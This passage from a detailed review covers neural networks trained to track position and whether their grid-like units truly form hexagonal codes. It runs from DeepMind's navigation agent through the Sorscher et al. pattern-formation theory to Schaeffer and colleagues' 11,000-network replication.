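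In a preliminary analysis of the trained connections, Cueva and Wei found no resemblance to the wiring of standard attractor models. They did not determine how the network produced its lattices.

### A larger network that predicts place cells

Later that year, Banino, Barry and colleagues described a larger network, trained at the AI company DeepMind, in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*. Its first stage is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory and what it discards. The LSTM has 128 units and receives the animal's forward speed and rate of turning. It feeds a linear layer of 512 units, whose activities are weighted sums of the LSTM's. The linear layer feeds the outputs, which predict the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells.

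The place cells have randomly chosen centres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Each cell's activity is a bell-shaped function of the animal's distance from its centre, divided by the sum of these functions over all the cells. The bell's width parameter is 1 cm, while neighbouring centres are typically more than 10 cm apart. At most positions the cell with the nearest centre therefore has almost all the activity, and the task is close to identifying which of the 256 centres is nearest.

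Banino and colleagues looked for grid cells in the linear layer. During training, they applied dropout to this layer, silencing a random half of its units at every time step, which kept the outputs from depending heavily on any one unit. Unlike the grid cells of the attractor model, the layer's units have no connections with one another, and the LSTM before it does the integrating.

After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. To find grid-like units, Banino and colleagues computed each unit's grid score on rings of several sizes and kept the highest score. They made a null distribution from 100 field shuffles of each rate map. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, averaged over units, was 0.37. Of the 512 units, 129 (25 percent) scored higher than this, whereas about 5 percent would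 be expected to if the real maps were like the shuffled ones. The team also scored the units of 500 untrained networks, which gave a lower threshold than the shuffles did.

The 129 grid-like units had spacings between 0.28 and 1.15 metres. Among statistical models that grouped these spacings into one to eight clusters, the best fit had three, centred on 0.47, 0.70 and 1.06 metres. Each centre is about 1.5 times the one before, close to the average ratio of 1.42 that Stensola and colleagues measured in rats. In a circular arena, the best fit had only two clusters, at 0.58 and 0.96 metres. Banino and colleagues grouped units by spacing alone, whereas the cells of a biological module also share an orientation.

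The result was easy to reproduce with the same settings. Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times from different random starting weights, and on average 23 percent of the units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. No grid-like units appeared without regularisation such as dropout, and later experiments tested how general this requirement is. The linear layer also contained units tuned to heading (10.2 percent), units active along borders (8.7 percent) and a few units that resembled place cells.

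### An agent that navigates to goals

Banino and colleagues wanted to test the idea that grid cells let an animal compute a straight route to a remembered goal. In the corridor with periods 3, 4 and 5 from the first section, if the animal is at position 1, its code is (1, 1, 1), and if the goal is at position 23, its code is (2, 3, 3). Subtracting the animal's code from the goal's gives (1, 2, 2), which is the code of 22, the distance to the goal. The animal could compute this without ever having walked the route. With place cells, the codes of two distant positions have no active cells in common, so comparing them gives little information about how far apart the positions are.

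The researchers built a version of their network, with 256 units in the linear layer, into an agent that navigates three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it gets 10 points and is moved to another starting point. Its position-tracking network receives noisy velocity signals. A vision network estimates place-cell and head-direction activity from the image, but the position-tracking network receives these estimates only 5 percent of the time.

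Banino and colleagues trained a second LSTM to choose the agent's actions, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. Its inputs include the linear layer's current activity and the layer's activity when the agent last reached the goal. The researchers call these the current grid code and the goal grid code, although the layer also contains heading, border and irregular units.

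They compared this grid-cell agent with several others. The place-cell agent received the true activity of simulated place and head-direction cells for its current position and for the goal. Another agent, A3C, had a standard reinforcement-learning architecture with no position code. A professional game player also attempted two of the tasks after ten practice episodes in each. The table gives average scores per episode.

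| Environment | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | A3C agent | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square arena, unmarked goal | 289 | 238 | 112 | – |
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Several rooms, doors change at random | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze than in training | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |
| Sunburst maze with shortcuts | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | – |

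Episodes lasted 90 seconds, except in the larger maze, where they lasted 210 seconds.

The sunburst maze is based on a classic experiment with rats. Five parallel corridors, each with a door, lie between the start and the goal. At first only the door at one end is open, so the agent has to take a detour. After the agent reaches the goal, all the doors open. The grid-cell agent then preferred the doors that led most directly to the goal.

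In a second maze, the double E-maze, the shortest corridors were closed at both ends throughout training, so the agents never saw inside them. The grid-cell and place-cell agents performed about equally well during training. When the researchers opened the corridors, the grid-cell agent took the shortcut, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer route it had learned.

The place-cell agent had perfect information about its position, so errors in tracking position cannot explain its lower scores. Banino and colleagues also checked whether its set of place cells was unsuitable. Two versions with cell numbers and field sizes matched to the grid-cell agent scored 212 and 225 in the open arena, below the original place-cell agent. Another agent had the same position-tracking network as the grid-cell agent but passed on the network's predictions of place and heading instead of the linear layer's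 activity, and it performed much worse. This last comparison is the closest, and it shows that the linear layer's activity was more useful for choosing actions than the outputs computed from it. It doesn't show that the hexagonal pattern made the difference, because the two layers differ in many other ways.

### Interventions on the goal code

In the open arena, Banino and colleagues then replaced the stored goal code with the linear layer's activity from another position the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that position and circled there, although no goal was there. The code therefore carries enough information to direct the agent to a place. An agent trained without a goal code scored 123, close to A3C's 112.

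Neither experiment separates the grid-like units from the others in the layer, so the team also silenced selected units. They first trained an agent with a random 20 percent of its goal code set to zero, changing the selection every 100 training steps, so that it would learn to cope with an incomplete code. They then chose the best-performing agent and ran 100 episodes under each of three conditions:

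- Silencing the quarter of units with the highest grid scores gave an average score of 126.1.
- Silencing a random quarter, while sparing units strongly tuned to heading, gave 152.5.
- Silencing 64 units that had as many fields as grid-like units but scored below 0.37 gave 151.7.

With the highest-scoring grid units silenced, the agent reached about two and a half fewer goals per episode than with other units silenced. The distance to the goal also became harder to decode from the activity of the LSTM that chose the agent's actions. The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.38, compared with 0.45 after random silencing.

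The third condition is a good control because it rules out the possibility that any unit with several fields matters as much as a grid-like one. But units with high grid scores may also differ from the others in the spacing or smoothness of their maps, and the experiment did not match the units on these properties. The researchers silenced units only in the stored goal code, so the result concerns the use of a remembered position, not path integration.

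The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because Banino and colleagues report no score for the specially trained agent with its code intact. They call the effect relatively mild and suggest that training with an incomplete code made the agent robust. But all three scores are far below the standard agent's 289, and 126.1 is about what the agent without a goal code achieved. The silencing may have removed most of the code's benefit, or the special training may have produced a weaker agent.

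In *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, a post on DeepMind's website, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) called the grid-like representations critical for this kind of navigation. That claim is too strong for a comparison of 126 with 152. They also wrote that neuroscience had made the agent easier to interpret by suggesting what to look for inside it.

### The comparison with filtered noise

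According to the DeepMind post, Cueva and Wei's lattices took on the shape of the arena, whereas DeepMind's units were typically hexagonal in both square and circular arenas. In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues questioned the claim about DeepMind's units. They noted in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* that the DeepMind patterns varied widely and that random mixtures of waves can look hexagonal by accident.

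The same group later quantified the objection in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), comparing the published rate maps with maps of random noise. They made each noise map by adding waves of random strength in all directions, leaving out any shorter than 16 pixels, and cutting out a square 40 pixels wide. The resulting maps have smooth peaks and troughs but no underlying lattice. The DeepMind units' grid scores were no higher than those of the noise maps.

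A small example shows how a map without a lattice can pass a test for six-fold symmetry. Suppose a unit has just three fields in the 2.2-metre arena, at the positions (40, 50), (120, 50) and (75, 125) in centimetres. Three fields form three pairs, and each pair gives the autocorrelogram two peaks, one for each direction of the shift that moves one field onto the other. There are therefore exactly six peaks around the centre:

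| Pair of fields | Distance | Directions of the two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 80 cm | 0° and 180° |
| First and third | 83 cm | 65° and 245° |
| Second and third | 87 cm | 121° and 301° |

Neighbouring peaks are 56 to 65 degrees apart, within the variation that Hafting and colleagues measured in real grid cells. Three fields at roughly equal distances from one another would be enough to give the map a high grid score, but they are too few to show that a pattern repeats.

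Smooth noise often comes close to this. Its shortest waves fit only two and a half times across the map, so the map holds only a few peaks, and they cannot be close together. The problem is greatest for widely spaced patterns. A true hexagonal lattice with a spacing of 1.06 metres, like that of the most widely spaced of the three clusters, would have only about five fields in the DeepMind arena.

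The field shuffle probably gave a different result because it scatters a map's fields at random, so some land close together and others far apart. A smooth map can then outscore its own shuffled versions just because its fields are more evenly spaced. Filtered noise has the same even spacing, so a map outscores it only if its fields are arranged more regularly than smoothness alone would produce.

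The noise scores depend on which waves the researchers leave out, and a fair comparison needs noise about as smooth as the rate maps. The comparison also covers the whole population of units, so a few could be truly hexagonal even if the distribution of scores looks like that of noise. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that a few have high scores. Despite these limits, the count of 129 grid-like units is no longer evidence of a hexagonal code. The three clusters of spacing are also harder to interpret, because the method measures the distance to the six nearest peaks whether or not they belong to a lattice.

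When Sorscher and colleagues also removed a wall of the arena and let the simulated animal walk out, the activity of the network's units usually froze at the values it had at the boundary. Real grid cells continue their pattern when experimenters remove a wall. DeepMind's agent scored well in a maze larger than the one it had trained in, but it could see its surroundings, so its score doesn't show that the position code extended into the new area.

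Both 2018 networks learned to track position inside the arenas where they trained. Cueva and Wei also found periodic maps, with a lattice that depended on the shape of the walls. The evidence that Banino and colleagues found hexagonal maps depends on which null distribution is used. A quarter of their units passed the field shuffle, but the population scored no higher than smooth noise.

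## Why some trained networks form hexagons: the pattern-formation theory

In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues argued that the 2018 networks formed square and irregular maps because the pattern depends on the readout target and on whether the hidden units can have negative activity. They also worked out mathematically when hexagons should form. In 2023, Sorscher and colleagues analysed a trained network that forms hexagons to find out how it tracks position.

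### Two changes to a simple network

The 2023 network is a plain recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units. Their activities follow the rule hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U vₜ) from the first section, where W contains the connections between units and U the connections from the velocity input. Weighted sums of these activities predict the activity of 512 simulated place cells in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Each place cell has a centre-surround shape, which is a bell-shaped curve minus another twice as wide, so its activity is positive near its centre and negative in a ring around it.

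With tanh as the function f, the hidden units can have negative activity. This version tracked position about as well as DeepMind's much more complicated network and developed similar irregular maps. Sorscher and colleagues then made two changes:

- They replaced tanh with a rectifier, which turns negative values into zero. Many units now developed regular hexagonal maps.
- They added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the recurrent connections. The network could now track position after the simulated animal walked out through a removed wall, where the activity of DeepMind's units had usually frozen.

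Rectification mainly raised grid scores, which were higher on average than in tanh networks at every strength of weight decay. Weight decay mainly improved tracking outside the arena, and stronger decay helped more until training failed. Inside the arena, both rectified and tanh networks could learn the task well, so low error there did not require hexagons.

The same group also tried different targets in three architectures: this recurrent network, DeepMind's LSTM, and a single-layer network that receives place-cell activity directly and does no path integration. In all three networks, broad bell-shaped place cells produced square maps, while centre-surround place cells produced irregular maps, or hexagonal ones when combined with a ban on negative values.

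The single-layer network comes from Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*. They had already found that such a network forms squares when its connections can be positive or negative, and hexagons when they cannot be negative. Over about 1,500 simulations of each kind, a variant of the grid score averaged 0.30 without the constraint and 1.07 with it.

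### The encoding problem

These networks have one problem in common: the hidden units need rate maps from which a single layer of connections can reconstruct the place cells. Sorscher and colleagues isolated this problem and solved it for one hidden unit, leaving out velocity and recurrent connections. The task is to choose the unit's rate map g so as to minimise

‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1.

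Each column of P is the rate map of one place cell, listing its activity at many positions on the floor, and g lists one unit's activity at the same positions. The product gᵀP measures how much g overlaps with each place map, and these overlaps are the best readout weights. So g gᵀP is the best copy of the place maps the unit can produce, and the squared norm adds up the squared errors in that copy. The term σ(g) penalizes negative activity, and the condition gᵀg = 1 fixes the unit's total squared activity.

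Leaving the penalty aside for now, multiplying out the squared norm gives

‖P − g gᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ.

‖P‖² depends only on the target, so the error is smallest when gᵀΣg is largest. The matrix Σ has one entry for each pair of positions, and the entry is high when the same place cells are active at both. An eigenvector of Σ is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best g is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Finding it is the same calculation as principal component analysis, but without first subtracting the average.

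### Why the best maps are waves

The place cells cover the floor evenly, so the similarity between two positions depends only on the displacement from one to the other. Multiplying a map by Σ therefore replaces the value at each position with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. If the map is a plane wave (smooth parallel stripes), the result is a sum of shifted copies of that wave, which has the same direction and spacing as the original and can differ only in strength and sign. Plane waves are therefore the eigenvectors of Σ. In a real arena, the eigenvectors deviate slightly from plane waves because positions near the walls have neighbours on one side only.

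The eigenvalue of a wave is its power in the shape of a single place cell, or how strongly that shape contains stripes of that spacing. A plain bell contains long waves most strongly. In a centre-surround cell the contributions of the centre and the surround cancel for very long waves, and very short waves average out within the centre. The strongest waves have an intermediate length. If the two bells have widths s and 2s and equal volumes, the strength of a wave with frequency k (in radians per unit of distance) is proportional to

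exp(−s²k²/2) − exp(−2s²k²).

This is largest at a wavelength of about 6.5 times s, or about 65 cm for widths of 10 and 20 cm.

The place cells have round firing fields, so a wave's direction doesn't affect how good it is. If we plot each wave as a point, using its direction as the angle and its frequency as the distance from the origin, the best waves form a ring around the origin.

### Squares and mixtures

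In a square box, the available waves are approximately those that fit a whole number of times along each wall. A wave that fits m times from left to right and n times from top to bottom corresponds to the point (m, n). The network can use only the waves whose points are closest to the ring.

When the place cells are wide compared with the box, the ring is small. It may then pass close to only (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent two sets of stripes at right angles that add up to a square lattice. Plain bell-shaped place cells also produce a square lattice in a large box, because their eigenvalues are highest near the origin.

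A large ring passes close to many points. For example, (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4), (0, 5), (−3, 4) and (−4, 3) all lie exactly 5 units from the origin, so the six waves at these points are equally good. Any mixture of them is also equally good, and training does not favor regular mixtures. The resulting maps are usually irregular and only occasionally look hexagonal.

This fits the irregular maps in DeepMind's network, and Sorscher and colleagues obtained similar maps when they trained with DeepMind's extremely narrow place cells. The theory explains Cueva and Wei's square lattices less directly. Their network's readout target is a pair of x and y coordinates, and the similarity between two such pairs depends on where the positions are as well as on the displacement between them, so the derivation does not strictly cover this case.

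### Why nonnegative maps are hexagonal

The penalty σ(g) determines which of the otherwise equally good mixtures is best. Sorscher and colleagues approximated it by a power series, σ₀ + σ₁g + σ₂g² + σ₃g³, summed over all positions. The constant term is the same for every map, the linear term depends only on the map's average level, and the condition gᵀg = 1 fixes the quadratic term. The cubic term is therefore the first that can favour one mixture of waves over another.

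Cubing a sum of waves multiplies them three at a time. The product of three cosines is a sum of new cosines, whose frequencies come from adding and subtracting the original ones. Each new cosine averages to zero over the floor unless its frequency is zero. Three waves therefore contribute to the cubic term only if their frequencies, treated as arrows from the origin, sum to zero. On a ring, all the arrows have equal length, so three of them sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle when laid end to end, which means they point 120 degrees apart.

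An example shows why adding three such waves produces a hexagonal lattice. The wavelength is 60 cm, and the arrows point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The table gives the value of each cosine at several positions, with the positions measured in centimetres from a peak.

| Position | Wave at 0° | Wave at 120° | Wave at 240° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (60, 35) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
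| (0, 69) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (30, 17) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (20, 35) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The sum reaches 3 wherever the crests of all three waves coincide. The nearest such positions to (0, 0) are (0, 69), (60, 35), (60, −35) and the three points opposite them. These six neighbours are all 69 cm away and 60 degrees apart, as in the lattice of a grid cell. The spacing is about 1.15 times the wavelength.

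The table also shows why a ban on negative activity favours this pattern. Its peaks reach 3, but its troughs go down only to −1.5. The unit can avoid negative values by adding a constant to the whole map, but the constant uses up part of the fixed total of squared activity. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, because the positive and negative parts of a centre-surround cell cancel out over the floor. The best pattern is the one that leaves the largest share of squared activity in the waves:

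| Pattern | Waves | Peak | Trough | Constant needed | Share left in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 33% |
| Squares | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 20% |
| Hexagons | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

Dordek and colleagues made this argument in 2016. They also considered maps with weaker waves of other frequencies, which can fill in the troughs more efficiently than a constant. They found a hexagonal map with a share of 51 percent and proved that stripes and squares cannot exceed 50 percent. The margin is narrow, and the calculation assumes a very large arena and a sharply defined ring, but their simulations in finite arenas also favoured hexagons. Even when they started the network with stripes or squares, its map became a hexagonal lattice.

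Like rectification, any constraint that treats a map differently from its negative can have a cubic term, and Sorscher and colleagues found hexagons with several such constraints. The tanh function treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so it does not favor hexagons.

### What the derivation predicts

The best wavelength is proportional to the width of the place cells. For a surround twice as wide as the centre, the formulas above give a grid spacing of about 7.5 times the width of the centre. In Dordek and colleagues' simulations, spacing increased linearly with the width of the centre, with almost exactly this slope.

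Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, tested the two conditions for hexagons with a different learning method, predictive coding. This method adjusts each connection using only the activity and prediction errors of the units it joins, which makes it a more plausible brain mechanism than backpropagation. Their recurrent network formed hexagonal maps when it had centre-surround targets and rectified units. With plain bell-shaped targets it tracked position equally well but formed no hexagons, and with tanh units its maps were irregular.

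They also trained a network without any velocity input. Its position estimates were worse than a guess that the animal never moved, yet its units had about the same grid scores as those of the network with velocity input. This agrees with the derivation, which doesn't involve movement. A hexagonal map is therefore not evidence that a network can path-integrate.

Path integration may also explain why the lattices of grid cells align. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the encoding problem alone produces two groups of lattices, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, which experimenters do not see in the brain. When a network must also path-integrate, all its lattices line up and form a single module. Shifted copies of one lattice are redundant as a code for position, but they make the position easy to update.

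The theory doesn't convincingly explain why grids form several modules, each with its own spacing. Dordek and colleagues trained a network with 50 output units and found two groups of spacings with a ratio of about 1.4, close to the average ratio in rats. Sorscher and colleagues argue that such ratios can arise from the shape of the simulated box. The lowest frequencies that fit into a square are in the proportions 1, √2, 2, √5 and 2√2, so ratios of √2 appear even if the learning process doesn't favor them. This probably explains the earlier result too, because Dordek and colleagues also used a square box.

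The choice of target is more controversial. Dorrell and Whittington note that a plain bell fits recorded place cells better than a centre-surround shape does. Critics of the theory also reported that hexagons are fragile. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagons appear exactly when the theory predicts they should (see the next section). At least in the single-layer network, hexagons can form without a suppressed ring around each place cell. Dordek and colleagues also obtained them from plain bells when the network received the changes in place-cell activity over time, which average to zero.

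### The connection to attractor networks

The mathematics of the encoding problem closely resembles that of the attractor model. If a program improves g in small steps, the map changes according to

dg/dt = −λg + Σg,

where λ keeps the total activity fixed. Sorscher and colleagues showed that with rectification and a constant input this has the same stable patterns as the attractor equation in the first section, with Σ in place of the connections between neurons. In the encoding problem, nearby positions on the floor reinforce each other and more distant ones suppress each other. In an attractor network, neurons on a sheet do the same. Both processes amplify waves of one length, and rectification combines three of them into a hexagonal pattern.

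However, one of the two patterns is the map of a single unit across the floor, which forms over the course of training, while the other is the activity of many neurons at one moment, which forms within a fraction of a second. The 2019 theory explains why a trained network should have hexagonal maps, but not how the network stores and updates its position, which Sorscher and colleagues left for later work.

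### Stable patterns in the trained network

Sorscher and colleagues studied this in 2023 using the 4,096-unit network. To remember an animal's position while it stands still, a network must have activity patterns that stay the same without input. To find such patterns, they set the velocity to zero and searched for patterns h that one step of the network leaves almost unchanged, by minimising the squared difference between h and f(Wh), the pattern after that step. They started the search from each position in a 100 × 100 grid over the floor.

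The patterns they found corresponded to positions in the arena. To see how these patterns were arranged, Sorscher and colleagues measured how strongly each unit's rate map resembles stripes in the directions 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and where the crests of these stripes lie. The position of the crests is the unit's phase φᵢ in that direction. For each direction they then calculated two weighted sums of the activity of all units,

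Σᵢ hᵢ cos φᵢ and Σᵢ hᵢ sin φᵢ,

and plotted one against the other.

The stable patterns formed a ring in each of the three plots. As the simulated animal crossed the arena, the network's activity went around the rings several times. The three plots use six dimensions in total, as many as Gardner and colleagues kept in their analysis of rat recordings, and account for 52 percent of the variation in the network's activity. The researchers chose the plots using the units' own maps, so the method might create rings where none exist. To check this, they repeated it on maps of smooth random noise, which did not give a comparable shape.

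The barcode also matched that of a torus. The four matching bars were all longer than any produced by shuffling each unit's rate map independently. This control is probably weaker than Gardner and colleagues' time shifts, because shuffling a rate map also destroys its smoothness.

As with the recordings from awake rats, the barcode alone cannot show that the network's connections keep its activity on the torus. The search for stable patterns is better evidence because it uses the network's connections without any velocity input.

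The torus is also only approximate. If it were exact, the network's activity would return to the same state whenever the animal moved by one lattice spacing. Across all 4,096 units, the activity came close to that state but did not reach it. It came much closer when the researchers included only units with high grid scores, so the difference comes from units with irregular maps.

### Sorting the units onto a sheet

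In the attractor model, a neuron's location on the sheet determines its connections. A trained network has no such sheet, and its units are numbered arbitrarily. Its matrix of nearly 17 million recurrent connections looks disordered, and so do the connections leaving any one unit.

Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on a sheet based on their activity. Each unit has three phases, one for each direction. In a perfect hexagonal map, two numbers determine all three phases, because two numbers are enough to describe any shift of the lattice across a flat floor. These numbers can serve as the unit's coordinates. For units with less regular maps, the team chose the coordinates that best fit the three phases. They then divided the units into 64 groups by the first coordinate and sorted each group by the second, which gave every unit its own place on a 64 × 64 sheet.

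On this sheet, the activity at any one moment formed a hexagonal pattern of bumps, as in Burak and Fiete's model. The researchers plotted the outgoing connections of three units against distance and direction on the sheet and saw almost no structure. When they averaged such plots over all units, a clear centre-surround pattern appeared, with excitation of nearby units and inhibition of those farther away.

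The sorting did not create this pattern, because it used only the units' activity, not their connections. Sorting units by their connections can make even random connections look organised. Sorscher and colleagues did sort by connections in a simpler network trained to track heading, and they included random matrices sorted the same way as a control.

They also examined which patterns of activity the connections amplify. The matrix W has ten large eigenvalues. The corresponding eigenvectors did not look like clear waves on the sheet, but some combinations of them closely resembled the six waves of a hand-designed attractor network, two for each of the three directions. The freedom to combine ten vectors explains little of this resemblance, because ten random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture on average about a quarter of one percent of any given wave. Separately, the researchers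 calculated how the connections affect waves of many lengths and directions, and found that the connections mainly amplify a few long waves.

The trained network stores position much as Burak and Fiete's model does, although no one could tell this from any single connection. The analysis succeeded because the researchers arranged the connections according to the units' activity, and because they knew what to look for. They measured phases at 0, 60 and 120 degrees because they expected a hexagonal lattice, and they arranged the units on a two-dimensional sheet because the attractor model has one. Someone who did not know that the network tracks position on a flat floor would have had little reason to do either.

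### How velocity moves the pattern

In Burak and Fiete's model, four groups of units with off-centre connections move the pattern. Sorscher and colleagues looked for these groups in the trained network by measuring the displacement on the sheet from each unit to the centre of its outgoing connections. These displacements form four clusters in a hand-designed network, but in the trained network they formed a single cloud centred on zero.

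The researchers then calculated the combined effect of all the units. A small velocity input v first changes the activity of the units that receive it, and on the next time step the change passes through the recurrent connections. The resulting push on unit i is

Δᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Uv)ⱼ,

where the sum includes only units that are already active, because a small input has no effect on a unit that the rectifier holds at zero.

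On the sorted sheet, this push excites the units just ahead of each bump and inhibits those just behind it, so the whole pattern moves in the direction that corresponds to the animal's movement. The push deviates from the correct direction along the torus by roughly the same angle everywhere. This is enough for accurate tracking, because the same velocity then moves the pattern by about the same amount wherever the animal is.

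As with storage, the attractor model's mechanism appears only in the sum over many units. The calculation doesn't show which units are necessary, so a later section describes experiments that remove units to find out. Dorrell and Whittington cite later work suggesting that band cells do the integrating in networks of this kind.

### Comparison with recorded neurons

Many units in the trained network have irregular maps, as do many neurons in the entorhinal cortex. The network's irregular units develop late in training, after many hexagonal ones have formed. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that they help with the readout. When the researchers reconstructed the place cells from perfect hexagonal maps of a single spacing, adding more of these maps soon stopped helping, but adding the network's irregular units kept improving the result because they help to tell the lattice's tiles apart.

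To test whether the network's irregular maps resemble the brain's, the researchers used recordings of 778 entorhinal neurons from rats searching for food. They approximated each neuron's rate map by a weighted sum of the network's maps, with a penalty that kept the number of maps in the sum small. They then repeated this with several other sets of maps. Maps from other animals' neurons gave an estimate of the best achievable result, and perfect hexagonal lattices with several spacings gave a low baseline. The trained network's maps did almost as well as those from other animals and much better than the perfect lattices.

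Two of the comparisons make this result less impressive. DeepMind's network did about equally well, even though its maps score no higher than smooth noise on six-fold symmetry. So did random maps that didn't come from a path-integrating network and matched the recorded neurons only in their average and their correlations between positions. A good fit to the recordings is therefore evidence that the network's maps vary across the floor in a similar way to the brain's, but it is weak evidence that the network uses the same code or mechanism.

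## The 11,000-network replication and the dispute that followed

By 2021, several groups had reported grid-like units in networks trained to track position, and some had presented these units as a natural result of learning the task. Banino and colleagues wrote that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". But each group had described only a few designs, so it was unclear how often networks that learn the task also develop grid-like units.

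In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings, using code the earlier groups had published. Fiete had co-designed the 2009 attractor model, the main alternative to trained networks as an explanation of grid cells.

### The sweep

Schaeffer and colleagues trained every network to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied these settings:

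- **Architecture:** a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, or one of two simpler gated networks (GRU and UGRNN).
- **Activation function:** sigmoid, tanh, a rectifier, or a linear function.
- **Optimiser:** plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam or RMSProp.
- **Readout target:** Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or one of three kinds of simulated place cell.
- **Other details:** dropout, weight decay, the method for setting the initial weights, and the random seed.

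For the place-cell targets, they also varied the width and number of each cell's fields and the size and strength of the suppressed ring. Training every combination would have taken too much computation, so they concentrated on settings close to those known to produce grids.

A network passed the navigation test if the position decoded from its output was off by less than 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. The grid-cell rule is very lenient for a large network. If a smooth random map had a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above 0.8, a network with 1,024 independent units with such maps would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one that did. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat their counts as upper bounds and show high-scoring units whose few fields form a triangle but no repeating pattern.

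*Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), a news article from Fiete's own McGovern Institute, reports that nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task and only about 10 percent of those had possible grid units. The 10 percent depends on which settings the researchers chose to sample, so it doesn't estimate how often grids arise in general. Comparing networks with different readout targets is more informative.

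### Which targets produced grids

| Readout target | What the network must output | Grid units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar | Distance and angle from a home point | None |
| Gaussian | Place cells with a plain bell-shaped field | None |
| Difference of Gaussians | A narrow bell minus a wide one, with heights set by the researcher | Almost none |
| Difference of softmaxes | A narrow bell minus a wide one, each first divided by its sum over all cells | Yes, at suitable widths |

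Networks trained on each kind of target could learn to track position accurately, so the task did not require the lattice. A later model, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, also path-integrates without grid cells.

The Cartesian result doesn't directly contradict Cueva and Wei, who found lattices in networks trained on a Cartesian target. Their lattices in a square arena were mostly rectangular, and the grid score doesn't detect rectangular lattices. The lattices also depended on noise and an activity penalty, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not list among the settings of their sweep.

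### Equal heights and equal volumes

The difference between the last two targets in the table decided whether grids appeared. The softmax divides each cell's bell by the sum of all the cells' bells at the same position. Bells twice as wide each cover four times the area, so the sum at each position is about four times as large, and the wide bell ends up about a quarter as high as the narrow one. The next table compares the softmax target with one that subtracts two bells of equal height. In both, the narrow bell has a width of 12 cm and a height of 1, and the wide bell has a width of 24 cm.

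| Distance from the cell's centre | Equal heights | Wide bell a quarter as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 0.75 |
| 12 cm | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| 24 cm | −0.47 | −0.02 |
| 36 cm | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| 48 cm | −0.14 | −0.03 |

When the heights are equal, the cell has no excited centre. According to the eigenvector theory of Sorscher and colleagues, the strongest pattern in such a target is flat, so no lattice should form. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on equal-height targets of many widths and found no grids.

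This agrees with the theory but not with its authors' description of their experiments. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, three papers by Sorscher, Nayebi and their co-authors gave the equal-height formula, but their code used softmaxes. Anyone who followed the written description would have failed to reproduce the result. The journal version by Sorscher and colleagues, however, gives the softmax formula in its methods.

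Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the heights of the two bells. According to the theory, a lattice can form only if the target's strongest waves have a definite, nonzero frequency and are short enough to fit in the arena. For the widths above, the ratio of the heights must therefore be between roughly 3 and 13. As predicted, no network outside this range formed a lattice, but most networks within it had grid scores no better than those of smooth noise.

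They searched this range more densely with another 1,086 runs. Only one run had higher grid scores than the networks trained on the best softmax target. In that run, the narrow bell was about 3.57 times as high as the wide one. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

The successful ratio is close to the one softmaxes produce, which is 4 in an unlimited space and slightly lower in a box, because the walls cut off more of the wide bell. Under the theory, targets this similar are nearly equivalent, so it doesn't explain why one of them usually fails. However, "one in 1,086" understates how often grids appeared, since a run counted only if it beat the best softmax networks. Some of the other runs may have contained a few grid units.

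### Spacing, modules and more realistic place cells

For the next experiments, the researchers used only softmax targets so that at least some grids would form. They varied the width of the place cells and found that wider cells produced more widely spaced lattices. Nearly every network had a single cluster of spacings, meaning that it had learned one module, whereas a rat has several.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the spacings of networks with different target widths, treating each network as one module of a larger system. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 typical of rats. These ratios depend on which widths the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence about the brain. The theory correctly predicts that spacing depends on width. But this dependence also means that a model's spacing can't serve as a prediction about animals unless something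 independent determines the width of the place cells.

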